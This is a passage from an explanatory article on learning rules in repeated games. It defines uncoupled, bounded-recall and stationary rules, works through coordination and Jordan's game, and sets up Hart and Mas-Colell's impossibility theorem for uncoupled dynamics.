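# Uncoupled, m-recall and stationary learning rules in games: what the restrictions mean and why they matter

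## Repeated games, Nash equilibrium and what it means to reach it

Game theory studies situations in which several people each choose an action and each person's payoff depends on everyone's actions. Its central solution concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The definition doesn't explain how players would reach one. A common answer is that they learn to, with the same players playing the game repeatedly and each adjusting to past play by some simple rule. Theorists sometimes justify the equilibrium concept itself in this way (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*).

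Much of the theory of learning in repeated games concerns rules that are uncoupled, m-recall and stationary. Roughly, this means that a player ignores the other players' payoffs, everything that happened more than m periods ago, and the date. Small changes in these restrictions determine whether any rule can guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium, as does the definition of "reaching" one.

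### The stage game

The stage game, which the players repeat, has two or more players, each with a finite set of actions. An action profile consists of one action for each player; A is the set of all profiles, and |A| is the number of profiles. Player i's payoff function, u_i, assigns a number to every profile. In this section's running example, two players each choose left (L) or right (R), and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

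| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: R** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are playing. Here L is the best reply to L, and R is the best reply to R. A profile in which every player plays a best reply is a pure Nash equilibrium, so this game has two, (L, L) and (R, R).

Players may also randomise. A mixed action assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and its payoff is the expected payoff. If player 1 plays L with probability p and player 2 plays L with probability q, each player's expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When q is one half, this equals one half for every p, so player 1 cannot gain by changing p. The same holds for player 2 when p is one half. Playing each action with probability one half is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, in mixed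 actions, and it gives each player half the payoff of either pure equilibrium.

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly mixed, but many have no pure one. In matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, so at every pure profile one of them would gain by switching. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Rinott and Scarsini that the share of games with exactly z pure equilibria tends to 1/(e · z!) as the number of players grows. With many players, then, about 37 per cent of games have no pure equilibrium.

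For mixed equilibria, theorists often require only an approximate equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium is a profile of mixed actions from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own action. Suppose both players of the coordination game play L with probability 0.6. Each has an expected payoff of 0.52 and could raise it to 0.6 by playing L with certainty, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 0.08 or more.

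Rinott and Scarsini's count covers only generic games, that is, games without ties. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives the definition relevant to the later results, in which a game is generic if every player always has exactly one best reply to the others' pure actions. The coordination game is generic because its players are indifferent only at the mixed equilibrium, where each faces a coin toss rather than a pure action. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can break a tie, but some results hold only for games without ties.

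### Playing it again and again

In each period t = 1, 2, 3, and so on, all players act at once, and then everyone sees the realised profile a(t) but not the probabilities that produced it. If player 2 plays R, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 chose R with certainty or at random. Hart and Mas-Colell call this standard monitoring.

The history before period t is the list a(1), …, a(t − 1). A strategy for player i assigns a mixed action to every possible history, and the probabilities it prescribes in a given period are that player's behaviour probabilities. Players randomise independently. "Strategy" always refers to the repeated game, while "action" and "equilibrium" refer to the stage game. The question is whether the strategies lead to an equilibrium of the stage game, not whether they are themselves the best way to play the repeated game.

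In a repeated game, choosing the action with the highest current payoff is often not best, because it ignores how the choice affects opponents' later play. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, give a game in which one action always earns player 1 exactly 1 more than her other action. If she keeps playing it, an opponent who learns from her past play settles on a reply that leaves her with 2. If she keeps playing the worse action, the opponent learns to answer that instead, and she gets 3. Fudenberg and Kreps admit that players who meet the same opponents repeatedly and yet act short-sightedly are "a fairly unsavory combination". Their best defence is to assume a large population, in which any two people rarely meet twice and nobody's action today has much influence on tomorrow's opponents.

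### How best-replying can fail

Suppose each player in the coordination game best-replies to the other's last action. If they start at (L, L), they stay there. If they start at (L, R), player 1 switches to R to match player 2, while player 2 switches to L to match player 1. The result is (R, L), another mismatch, and next period they swap back. They alternate forever and earn nothing, although in any period a switch by only one of them would have produced an equilibrium.

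Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, found the same pattern in large games. A potential game is one in which a single function measures every player's gain from switching; the coordination game is an example, since both players have the same payoffs. They drew the values of that function at random for two players with many actions each. They proved that, once the number of actions is large enough, simultaneous best-replying falls into a two-period cycle within log ε / log(3/4) periods with probability at least 1 − ε. For a probability of 99 per cent, that is about 16 periods. Play alternates between two profiles (a, b) and (a′, b′), and the crossed profiles (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria, as with left and right. This cycling seems to disappear with three or more players, since in their simulations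 the chance of reaching an equilibrium rose towards one as the number of actions grew.

A longer memory does not by itself ensure that players coordinate. In *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Sela and Herreiner (1997) let each player best-reply to the opponent's average play over the last k periods. For every k, they found a whole region of coordination games in which two such players may never match. In one case, player 1 much prefers to meet at L and player 2 much prefers to meet at R. Each plays their preferred action for k periods. By then, neither remembers the other doing anything else, so both switch at the same time and mismatch again, with player 1 at R and player 2 at L. One period later, both return to their preferred actions.

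A little randomness helps. In what Johnston and colleagues call the best-response dynamic with inertia, each player independently plays a best reply to last period's actions with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise repeats their own last action. From (L, R), both players switch with probability p² and neither switches with probability (1 − p)², and in both cases they still mismatch. With probability 2p(1 − p), exactly one of them switches and they match. They then stay matched, because each player's best reply is to repeat their last action. When p is one half, they have an even chance of matching in each period and wait two periods on average. When p is 0.9, the average wait is about five and a half periods because both players usually switch at once.

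Peyton Young showed in 2004 that this rule settles on a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any profile, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium. Some games with a pure equilibrium are not weakly acyclic.

### Play as a Markov chain

When players look back only one period and use the same rule at every date, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current profile. Play is then a Markov chain, a process that moves among a finite number of states with fixed transition probabilities that depend on the present state and not on the route to it. If the players look back m periods, the state is the list of the last m profiles, and there are |A| to the power m such lists. The coordination game has 4 states under one-period recall and 16 under two-period recall. For the rule with inertia and p equal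 to one half, the transition probabilities are these:

| From \ to | (L, L) | (L, R) | (R, L) | (R, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(L, L)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **(L, R)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **(R, L)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **(R, R)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A state is absorbing if the chain cannot leave it, as with the two matches here. A state is transient if the chain is certain to leave it for good eventually. The two mismatches are transient. Starting at (L, R), the chain spends an average of 1.5 periods there, counting the first, and 0.5 periods at (R, L), which add up to the two-period wait.

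Most of the convergence proofs in this field rest on the fact that such a chain reaches an absorbing state with probability 1 if every state has some path to one, however unlikely that path is. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves this in a few lines. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of steps n and a probability c above zero such that, from any state, the chain reaches an absorbing state within n steps with probability at least c. The chance that it has not reached one is at most 1 − c after n steps, at most (1 − c)² after 2n steps, and so on, which shrinks to zero. To show that a rule finds a pure equilibrium, a theorist therefore checks that the equilibrium states are absorbing and that every other state has a path to one of them.

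Without inertia (p = 1), the second condition fails, because (L, R) leads only to (R, L) and (R, L) leads only back to (L, R). These two states form what Hart and Mas-Colell would call an ergodic set, a group of states that the chain keeps revisiting and never leaves once inside. Proving that a rule fails usually means finding a set of states that the chain cannot leave and that contains no equilibrium.

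### Three things "reaching equilibrium" can mean

The players with inertia could mismatch forever, just as a fair coin could land heads every time. But with p equal to one half, the chance of t mismatches in a row after the first is (1/2)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows, so mismatching forever has probability zero. An event happens almost surely if it has probability one, even though exceptions are conceivable. This does not imply that it happens quickly.

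The most demanding goal for a game with a pure equilibrium is that play almost surely settles on one, meaning that from some period on the players choose the same pure equilibrium forever. The period and the equilibrium may differ from one run to the next. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) also describes a weaker requirement, convergence in probability, under which the probability of being away from equilibrium in period t only has to go to zero as t grows. An example from Fudenberg and Kreps shows the difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best reply, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Suppose each player nevertheless cooperates with probability 1/t in period t. The probability of seeing any cooperation in period t goes to zero, so play converges in probability, but almost surely cooperation never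 stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Play cannot settle on a mixed equilibrium in this sense, since players who randomise keep changing their actions. Its long-run frequencies can still be compared with the equilibrium. A player's marginal frequencies are the shares of past periods in which that player chose each action, and the joint frequencies are the shares in which each whole profile occurred. The two players who swap for ever each play L half the time, so their marginal frequencies converge to the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium the players randomise independently, so each of the four profiles should take up a quarter of the periods and the players should match half the time on average. But these players never match, and their joint frequencies are one half for each mismatch. Fudenberg and Kreps found the same problem under fictitious play, a classic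 rule by which each player plays a best reply to the opponent's whole record of play. In their example the marginal frequencies approach an equilibrium in which each player chooses one action two thirds of the time, while both players get zero round after round.

Fudenberg and Kreps concluded that learning to play a mixed equilibrium should mean that the behaviour probabilities themselves converge to it. The swappers fail this test because each plays L with probability 1 in one period and 0 in the next. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that when behaviour probabilities converge to an equilibrium, the joint frequencies of play do too, by the law of large numbers. The converse is false. Play also need not settle when behaviour probabilities converge. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the probability of defecting goes to one, but occasional cooperation never ends.

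The stronger standard for mixed equilibria is also harder to motivate. At a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent among the actions in the mixture, so no player gains by keeping to the exact proportions that make the others indifferent. Fudenberg and Kreps saw no natural way to solve this problem in their basic model, and then added small private shocks to each player's payoffs. With these shocks, each player strictly prefers one action each time they play, though they seem to be randomising to anyone who can't see the shocks.

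## The three restrictions defined, and the reasons for them

Theorists look for a single rule that leads play to an equilibrium in every game of some large class, as best reply with inertia does in weakly acyclic games. A rule for one known game is of little interest, since the players could agree on an equilibrium beforehand. The three restrictions apply to rules meant for a whole class of games.

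### A recipe for every game

Hart and Mas-Colell call such a recipe a strategy mapping. They hold the players and their actions fixed, so that games differ only in their payoffs. A game is then a list of payoff functions, U = (u_1, …, u_N), one for each of the N players. A strategy mapping f assigns every player a repeated-game strategy in every game, and f_i(U) is player i's strategy in game U. The part of it that applies in period t, written f_i,t, turns the history a(1), …, a(t − 1) into a mixed action. The restrictions are as follows:

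- The mapping is uncoupled if f_i(U) = f_i(u_i) for every player i and every game U. A player's strategy then depends on the game only through that player's own payoffs.
- The mapping has m-recall if, in every period t > m, f_i,t depends on the history only through the last m profiles, a(t − m), …, a(t − 1).
- An m-recall mapping is stationary if f_i,t is the same function f_i for all t > m.

Other authors write R or r instead of m, and *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) calls a 1-recall rule historyless. The definitions do not restrict play in the first m periods because the players do not yet have m periods to look back on.

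Best reply with inertia meets all three conditions. To follow it, a player needs only her own payoffs, last period's profile and a fixed probability p of best-replying. If p depended on the period t, say p = 1/t, the rule would still be uncoupled and 1-recall but not stationary.

Recall covers only realised actions. A player who chose L with probability 0.9 but played R remembers the R and not the 0.9, even though the probability was her own. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) uses a version of uncoupled dynamics that gives players more information, since each observes the others' mixed strategies after every period. A player then learns at once what she could otherwise only estimate from a long run of actions, so results proved under one definition do not automatically carry over to the other.

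### Uncoupledness compares games

If player 1 has the same payoff function in two games, an uncoupled mapping must give her the same strategy in both. She can behave differently in the two games only after she has seen different play.

Suppose player 2's payoffs in the coordination game change so that he gets 1 for playing R and 0 for playing L, whatever player 1 does. Then (R, R) is the only equilibrium, whereas (L, L) was also one before. Player 1's payoffs haven't changed, so under an uncoupled mapping she must start both games in the same way. She may later notice that player 2 keeps playing R and respond to that. She may even guess at his reasons, since uncoupledness rules out knowing his payoffs but not drawing inferences from his actions.

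Uncoupledness is therefore a property of a mapping from games to strategies, not of a single strategy such as player 1's "always play L" in the coordination game. One mapping might have her play L in every game, and that mapping is uncoupled because it ignores payoffs. Another might have her play L in the coordination game because (L, L) is an equilibrium, and R in the modified game because (R, R) is. The second mapping is not uncoupled, although both give her the same strategy in the coordination game. The same is true of any strategy in any single game, so uncoupledness restricts her play only when a mapping has to cover several games.

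Uncoupledness also has little force when the family of games is narrow. In a two-person zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so u_2 = −u_1 and each player can work out the other's payoffs from her own. A mapping that has to cover only zero-sum games can therefore let each player calculate an equilibrium and play her part of it from the first period. This is formally uncoupled, because she needs only her own payoffs for the calculation. The same method works if the family contains only games in which both players always receive the same payoff. There may then be several equilibria, but the mapping can include a convention for choosing one, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Uncoupledness allows shared conventions that the players could have adopted before learning anyone's payoffs.

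*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) lists special families of games in which uncoupled rules do reach Nash equilibria, including two-person zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest thinking of a special family as information about the other players' payoffs. Success within such a family is therefore weak evidence about what uncoupled players can do in general. A proper test of uncoupledness requires a family in which knowing u_1 does not determine u_2.

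An uncoupled rule still lets player 1 use her whole payoff function, including the payoffs of actions she has never tried, and see what everyone does. Completely uncoupled rules, which a later section covers, let her use only her own past actions and the payoffs she received.

### How large a rule is

An m-recall stationary strategy is a finite table with one row for each of the |A|^m lists of profiles that the player might remember. With two players and three actions each, there are 9 profiles, so the table has 9 rows when m = 1, 81 when m = 2 and 729 when m = 3. Each row contains a mixed action, which takes two numbers to specify because the three probabilities sum to 1. A strategy therefore consists of 18 numbers when m = 1 and 162 when m = 2. If players may not randomise, there are still 3^9, or 19,683, different strategies when m = 1 and about 4 × 10^38 when m = 2.

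The table also grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, which gives over a million rows at m = 2.

Without the other two conditions, these tables would be even larger. A 1-recall rule that may use the date needs 9 separate rows for every period. A rule with unlimited recall needs a row for each possible history, and the game with three actions each has about 3.5 billion possible histories after ten periods. Uncoupledness limits the number of tables, not their length. A player has one table for each payoff function she might have, instead of one for each combination of all the players' payoff functions.

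Every m-recall rule is also an (m + 1)-recall rule, since a player with the longer recall can ignore the oldest period. Lengthening recall can therefore only enlarge the set of available rules, but this does not determine which rules players end up using. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) carries outcomes over from shorter to longer recall in the same way. It also shows that the length of recall can affect which equilibrium players learn in the long run, even when the parameters of the learning process stay fixed.

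### Breaking one restriction at a time

None of the three conditions follows from the other two. For each, there is a simple rule that violates it and respects the rest.

Suppose a mapping picks one equilibrium for each game and has every player play their part of it in every period. The players don't need to remember past play or know which period it is, but the mapping is coupled because the choice of equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 paper has a continuous-time version, in which play moves straight towards the equilibrium. Play always converges to it, but the players must know the equilibrium in advance.

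Unlike players who follow this rule, uncoupled players cannot ignore past play. If player 1 has the same payoffs as in the coordination game, the equilibrium is (L, L) against an opponent who always prefers L and (R, R) against one who always prefers R. If she ignored past play, she would behave identically against both opponents and so fail to play the equilibrium action against at least one.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects forever, follows a rule that violates only the recall condition. The rule does not depend on anyone's payoffs or on the date. A machine with two internal states, one for cooperating and one for punishing, could run it. Yet no finite recall is long enough. With m = 100, for example, the last 100 profiles are the same whether both players cooperated for 101 periods or the opponent defected in period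 1 and both then cooperated for 100 periods. But the player should cooperate after the first history and defect after the second.

The second history is odd because the player should have been punishing all along, but a strategy has to cover every possible history, including those that follow the player's own slips. A player who never slipped could use her own last action as a reminder and defect unless both players cooperated last period. That rule has 1-recall and produces the same play as the original except after slips. This reminder isn't available in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989), where recall covers only the other player's moves.

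One rule that is not stationary has the players best-reply to last period's actions in even periods and choose at random in odd ones. After (L, R) in the coordination game, player 1 plays R for certain if the next period is even and tosses a coin if it is odd. Besides the date, she needs only her own payoffs and one period of recall.

A strategy can have short recall and still depend on the date. Mailath and Olszewski use such strategies in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* to construct equilibria of repeated games. They can remove the dependence on the date if the players have enough actions, presumably because the actions can then carry information that the calendar would otherwise supply. Theorists were combining bounded recall with stationarity well before anyone had defined uncoupledness, as in Lehrer's *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies* (1988).

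### Where the familiar rules fall

The table classifies these three examples and the best-known learning rules. The definition of stationarity strictly applies only to rules with finite recall, so for the others the last column shows whether the date matters in some looser sense.

| Rule | Uncoupled | Recall | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play your part of a chosen equilibrium | No | None needed | Yes |
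| Punish for ever after one defection | Yes | Unbounded | No use of the date |
| Best-reply in even periods, randomise in odd ones | Yes | 1 | No |
| Best reply with inertia | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Best reply to average play over the last k periods | Yes | k | Yes |
| Young's adaptive play | Yes | m | Yes |
| Fictitious play | Yes | Unbounded | Only in terms of running totals |
| Regret matching | Yes | Unbounded | Only in terms of running totals |

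Peyton Young introduced adaptive play in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). Different people play the game in each period. Each player sees a random sample of s of the last m periods, best-replies to the actions in that sample, and occasionally makes a mistake. The rule requires no knowledge of the opponent's payoffs. For a two-by-two game and m = 10, play is a Markov chain with 4 to the power 10, or about a million, states. Sampling can partly replace the inertia used earlier, because two players who draw different samples may respond differently to the same past and so need not keep switching in step. Play never settles permanently because of the mistakes, but Young showed that when mistakes are very rare, the players in a coordination game typically spend almost all of the time at one particular equilibrium.

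Fictitious play has unbounded recall because it uses the opponent's whole record. Whether it also requires the date depends on what the player stores. Let x be the share of past periods in which the opponent played L. After period t, the player updates x by adding 1/t times the difference between the newest observation (1 for L, 0 for R) and the old x. One observation can move x by at most 0.1 in period 10 and at most 0.001 in period 1,000. A player who remembered x but not the date could not make this update. She could instead keep raw counts of L and R, which doesn't require the date, but the counts grow without limit. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in continuous time, rescaling the time axis can remove the shrinking step.

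Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, has the same character. The introduction to their collected papers, *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (2012), describes it as follows. A player whose last action was j works out, for each alternative k, what her average payoff would have been if she had played k every time she actually played j. Her regret for k is the amount by which this exceeds her actual average, or zero if it doesn't. She switches to each k with a probability proportional to her regret for it, and otherwise repeats j.

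The two players who alternated between (L, R) and (R, L) never matched, so after ten periods player 1's average payoff is zero. Suppose her last action was L. She has played L five times, each time against R. Had she played R then, she would have matched five times out of ten, so her regret for R is 0.5. In Talebi's version of the rule, she switches with a probability equal to her regret divided by a constant, which must exceed 2 in this game. With a constant of 4, that probability is 1/8. Player 2 has the same regret, so if he uses the same rule, he also switches with probability 1/8, and the chance that exactly one of them switches is 7/32, or about 22 per cent.

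The player computes regrets from her own payoffs and from observed actions, so the rule is uncoupled. She averages them over the entire past, so the rule does not have finite recall. But Hart and Mas-Colell note that it depends in a stationary way on a finite number of summary statistics, which the player can easily update. If everyone uses regret matching, the joint frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players first receive signals that do not affect payoffs. In the coordination game, for example, both could play L on sunny days and R on cloudy ones. With regret matching, the players' common history serves as the signal.

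### Why ignore the others' payoffs?

Hart and Mas-Colell's main reason for uncoupledness is that players can more easily observe what others do than why they do it. A shop owner can see a rival's prices, but not the rival's costs or how much the rival minds losing market share. In many settings, a player therefore doesn't know the others' payoffs. In their 2012 introduction, Hart and Mas-Colell also present uncoupledness as a kind of simplicity. They are interested in rules that people might follow, and a player who ignores other people's objectives has much less to keep track of.

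Similar conditions had appeared in other fields. Mechanism design studies how to design institutions, such as auctions, for participants whose preferences are private. Leonid Hurwicz, who worked in that field, called a procedure "privacy-preserving" or "decentralized" if each participant responds based on their own characteristics and the messages they see. In computer science, distributed computation involves several machines that each hold part of the input and must communicate to find the answer. Learning in games fits this description closely, with payoff functions as the private inputs, actions as the messages, and the equilibrium as the answer. Engineers have applied regret matching to sensor networks and wireless devices partly because each device can run it locally, without central instructions.

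The closest parallel in economics is price adjustment. An economy is in competitive equilibrium when supply equals demand in every market at once. An obvious way to get there is to raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus, one market at a time. Donald Saari and Carl Simon studied such processes in 1978 and found, in Hart and Mas-Colell's summary, that no price adjustment process is certain to reach equilibrium in general if each good's price has to adjust without regard to conditions in the other markets. Adjusting prices this way resembles learning to play a game without regard to the other players' payoffs. The parallel suggests that equilibrium is hard to reach with dispersed information outside games too.

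An uncoupled player can always work out her best reply, because she sees the others' actions and knows her own payoffs. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, therefore attribute the difficulty of ordinary games to coordinating on an equilibrium, not to reacting to what one has seen. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that players who know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs have enough information to be in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that uncoupled players have exactly this information, and conclude that converging to an equilibrium is more demanding than being in one.

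Part of the reason is that no uncoupled player can recognise an equilibrium alone. Player 1 can tell that she is best-replying, but not whether player 2 is, so player 2 may be about to change his action even when she has no reason to change hers. Jaggard and colleagues therefore describe the search for an equilibrium as a truly distributed task. They note that the players can solve it by exhaustive search if uncoupledness is the only restriction. The restrictions on memory and on the use of the date make the problem hard for randomising players.

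### Why limit memory?

The usual reason for limiting recall is that people and machines have limited capacity. Aumann proposed bounded recall and finite automata in 1981 as two ways to model bounded rationality in repeated games, and they are still the two most common models of bounded complexity, according to *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019). Talebi makes the corresponding engineering argument that a player whose rule uses the whole history has to process more and more data as play proceeds, and that a machine running the rule may need a number of internal states that grows without bound. In fictitious play with two actions, for instance, the player must distinguish t + 1 possible counts of the opponent's actions after t periods.

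Aumann and Sorin bounded recall for a different reason, which concerns cooperation. They studied two-person games with common interests, in which one outcome is best for both players. For example, both players might get 2 if both choose action A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, and always doing so is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Aumann and Sorin supposed that each player attaches a small probability to the other being an automaton with bounded recall, and that the possible automata include every one that always repeats one action. They proved that, if the game is long enough and these probabilities are small enough, pure-strategy equilibria exist and all of them give both players close to the best payoff.

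The argument depends on players being willing to experiment. Suppose play is stuck at the inferior outcome, and player 1 starts playing the good action every time. Player 2 will come to suspect that she is an automaton, and will want to try different actions to find out which one, so that he can choose his best response. If all possible automata have bounded recall, this is safe, because any wrong move will eventually drop out of the automaton's memory. If some of them punish for ever after one wrong move, he may not dare to experiment, and play stays at the inferior outcome. Aumann and Sorin conclude that "people must be willing to forget past grievances". Requiring the automata to be simple isn't enough, since the one that punishes for ever has just two states.

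That result concerns players who maximise their payoffs and doubt one another's rationality, so it does not directly justify m-recall as a description of learning. It does show that the length of memory can matter even when computing power does not. In a similar earlier exercise, Aumann, Mordecai Kurz and Jonathan Cave let each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma respond only to the opponent's last move. A strategy then consists of an opening move and a reply to each of two possible moves, so there are eight strategies. They repeatedly removed strategies that were never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, until one remained. A player using the remaining strategy starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so two such players cooperate throughout.

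One weakness of m-recall as a model of limited capacity is that a player remembers everything from the last m periods and nothing earlier, whereas people may remember one betrayal for decades and forget what they did last Tuesday. Hart and Mas-Colell call finite recall a special, though natural, way to limit the influence of the past. They also consider finite memory, under which a player may choose what to retain. The distinction between finite recall and finite memory matters for mixed equilibria.

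Recall limits also matter in the quantum games of Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, where strategies are quantum states and each player receives a physical copy of the opponent's current state without being told what it is. Their conditions resemble the three here. The rule must be uncoupled, memoryless and autonomous (it does not use the date). They found a family of only four games in which every such rule fails. Two bits of memory are enough to solve the problem. The player stores a guess about which of four states the opponent is using, tests it every round, and changes it when the test fails. In the ordinary version of these games, a player who best-replies to the last round reaches the equilibrium within two rounds without this memory.

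### Why do without a clock?

A player who uses the date has to know when the game began, and all players have to agree on it. Under a stationary rule, a player who joins in period 5,000 needs to know only the last m profiles.

Jaggard and colleagues connect this with self-stabilisation, a standard requirement in distributed computing. A system is self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a stable state from every initial state. For m-recall players, the desired stable states are those in which they have repeated a pure equilibrium m times and will continue to do so. If a stationary rule reaches such a state from every initial state, it also recovers from errors. If someone presses the wrong button, or a fault scrambles a machine's record of recent play, the players are in another state from which the rule will again reach a stable one.

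Rules that depend on the date need not have this property. Suppose the players experiment for 1,000 periods and from then on repeat the previous period's actions. If one of them makes a mistake in period 1,001, that player will repeat it for ever. The shrinking steps of fictitious play cause a milder form of the same problem. If player 2 has played L for 1,000 periods and then changes permanently to R, player 1 needs to observe R more than 1,000 times before it becomes her best reply to his record in the coordination game. If she looked back only ten periods, she would change after observing R six times.

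Another, more technical reason to exclude the date is that, given enough time, players could otherwise use their early actions as a code to tell each other their payoffs, which would defeat the purpose of uncoupledness. A later section covers what players can do when their rules can depend on the date.

### No assumption of rationality

None of the three conditions requires a player to act sensibly. A player could always choose the action that would have earned her the least against the others' last actions. Her rule would be uncoupled, 1-recall and stationary, because it uses only her own payoffs and the last period's actions, and does not depend on the period number. Jaggard and colleagues call uncoupledness an informational restriction rather than a behavioural one, since it limits what players know but not what they do with that knowledge.

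Earlier authors had mostly imposed behavioural conditions. From Lloyd Shapley's work of 1964 onwards, they showed that various processes in which players move towards better payoffs fail to reach Nash equilibrium in some games. These processes are also uncoupled, because a player's good reply depends on her own payoffs and not on the other players' payoffs. The failures could therefore have come from how the players pursued their interests or from their lack of information about each other's payoffs. By dropping the behavioural conditions, Hart and Mas-Colell could ask whether the lack of information was enough by itself to cause the failure.

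The three restrictions do not require a rule to be sensible, which makes impossibility results stronger and possibility results weaker. An impossibility result covers every uncoupled, m-recall, stationary rule, including foolish ones and ones nobody has thought of. In a possibility result, the rule that succeeds may rely on behaviour that no sensible person would adopt, such as choosing at random until an equilibrium happens to occur.

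*Adaptive Heuristics* (Hart, 2005) divides models of how play changes over time into three classes, which offer a way to judge how plausible a rule is. In learning models, players hold explicit beliefs about the game and their opponents and update them by Bayes' rule, which requires a high degree of rationality. In evolutionary models, individuals inherit their behaviour, and selection and mutation change how common each type is, so nobody has to reason. Adaptive heuristics lie between these two classes. They are simple rules under which players move in directions that seem to improve their payoffs. Fictitious play and regret matching are examples, and Johnston and colleagues also include best reply with inertia. In Hart's view, regret-based rules connect the rational and behavioural views, because they lead in the long run to frequencies of play that fully rational players could also have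 produced.

A rule can meet all three restrictions without being adaptive in this sense, and requiring even weak adaptiveness can make success impossible. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper considers the requirement that players never choose the action that is currently worst for them. When each player has only two actions, this means always best-replying. In James Jordan's three-player game, where each player wants to mismatch another, players who always best-reply do not converge to the only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's successful rules therefore have to let players experiment with actions that look bad.

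## Smooth deterministic adjustment: the impossibility theorem of 2003

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem concerns players who adjust their mixed actions continuously, instead of choosing a new action in each period. The state of play at time t is the profile of mixed actions, x(t). A rule, which theorists call a dynamic, determines how fast and in what direction each player's mixed action changes. The dynamic is uncoupled if each player i's rate of change is a function F_i(x; u_i) of the current profile and her own payoff function.

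### The conditions

F_i does not depend on the date or on earlier profiles, so the dynamic is stationary and the players' memory is about as short as under a 1-recall rule. The dynamic is also deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same path. In one respect these players know more than players under standard monitoring, because they see one another's mixed actions and not just the realised ones.

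Hart and Mas-Colell require convergence only in families of games where each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so players do not have to choose among several. A dynamic is Nash-convergent for such a family if, in every game in the family, play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point and stays there once it arrives.

Hart and Mas-Colell also impose two more technical conditions. The first is that the functions F_i are smooth, meaning that they have continuous derivatives. Near the equilibrium, a smooth dynamic is approximately linear and can be described by a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix. Each entry gives the effect of a small deviation in one variable on the rate of change of another. The eigenvalues of the matrix determine whether small deviations grow or die out. A deviation associated with a real eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to e^(λt), so it dies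 out if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Complex eigenvalues produce oscillations, which die out if the real part is negative and grow if it is positive. The second condition is that every eigenvalue at the equilibrium has a negative real part, so that all small deviations die out exponentially.

They proved that no uncoupled dynamic can meet all these conditions for a family that includes every game in a neighbourhood of one particular game, however small that neighbourhood is.

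The title *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* mentions only one of the theorem's conditions, and summaries often leave out the others too. For example, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues write in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) that uncoupled learning dynamics fail to converge even in games with a single equilibrium. The 2003 theorem does not apply to players who randomise their adjustments, use the date, or remember anything beyond the current profile.

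### Jordan's game

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's two games is the mismatching game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a circle and each chooses L or R. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The table gives player i's payoff, which depends only on her own action and the next player's.

| | Next player: L | Next player: R |
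|---|---|---|
| **Player i: L** | 0 | b_i |
| **Player i: R** | 1 | 0 |

In Jordan's game b_1, b_2 and b_3 all equal 1. The proof also uses games in which they are slightly larger or smaller.

None of these games has a pure equilibrium, because three players choosing between two actions cannot all differ from the next player in the circle. An equilibrium also cannot have only some players randomising. If player 1 used a pure action, player 3 would have a single best reply to it, and player 2 would have a single best reply to player 3, so everyone would be playing a pure action. All three must therefore randomise, and each must be indifferent between L and R.

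Let x_i be the probability that player i chooses L. Player 3 expects b_3(1 − x_1) from L and x_1 from R, and these are equal when x_1 = b_3/(1 + b_3). Player 1's equilibrium probability therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on her own. Similarly, player 1's payoffs determine x_2 and player 2's payoffs determine x_3. When all three parameters equal 1, everyone plays L with probability one half.

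### The proof

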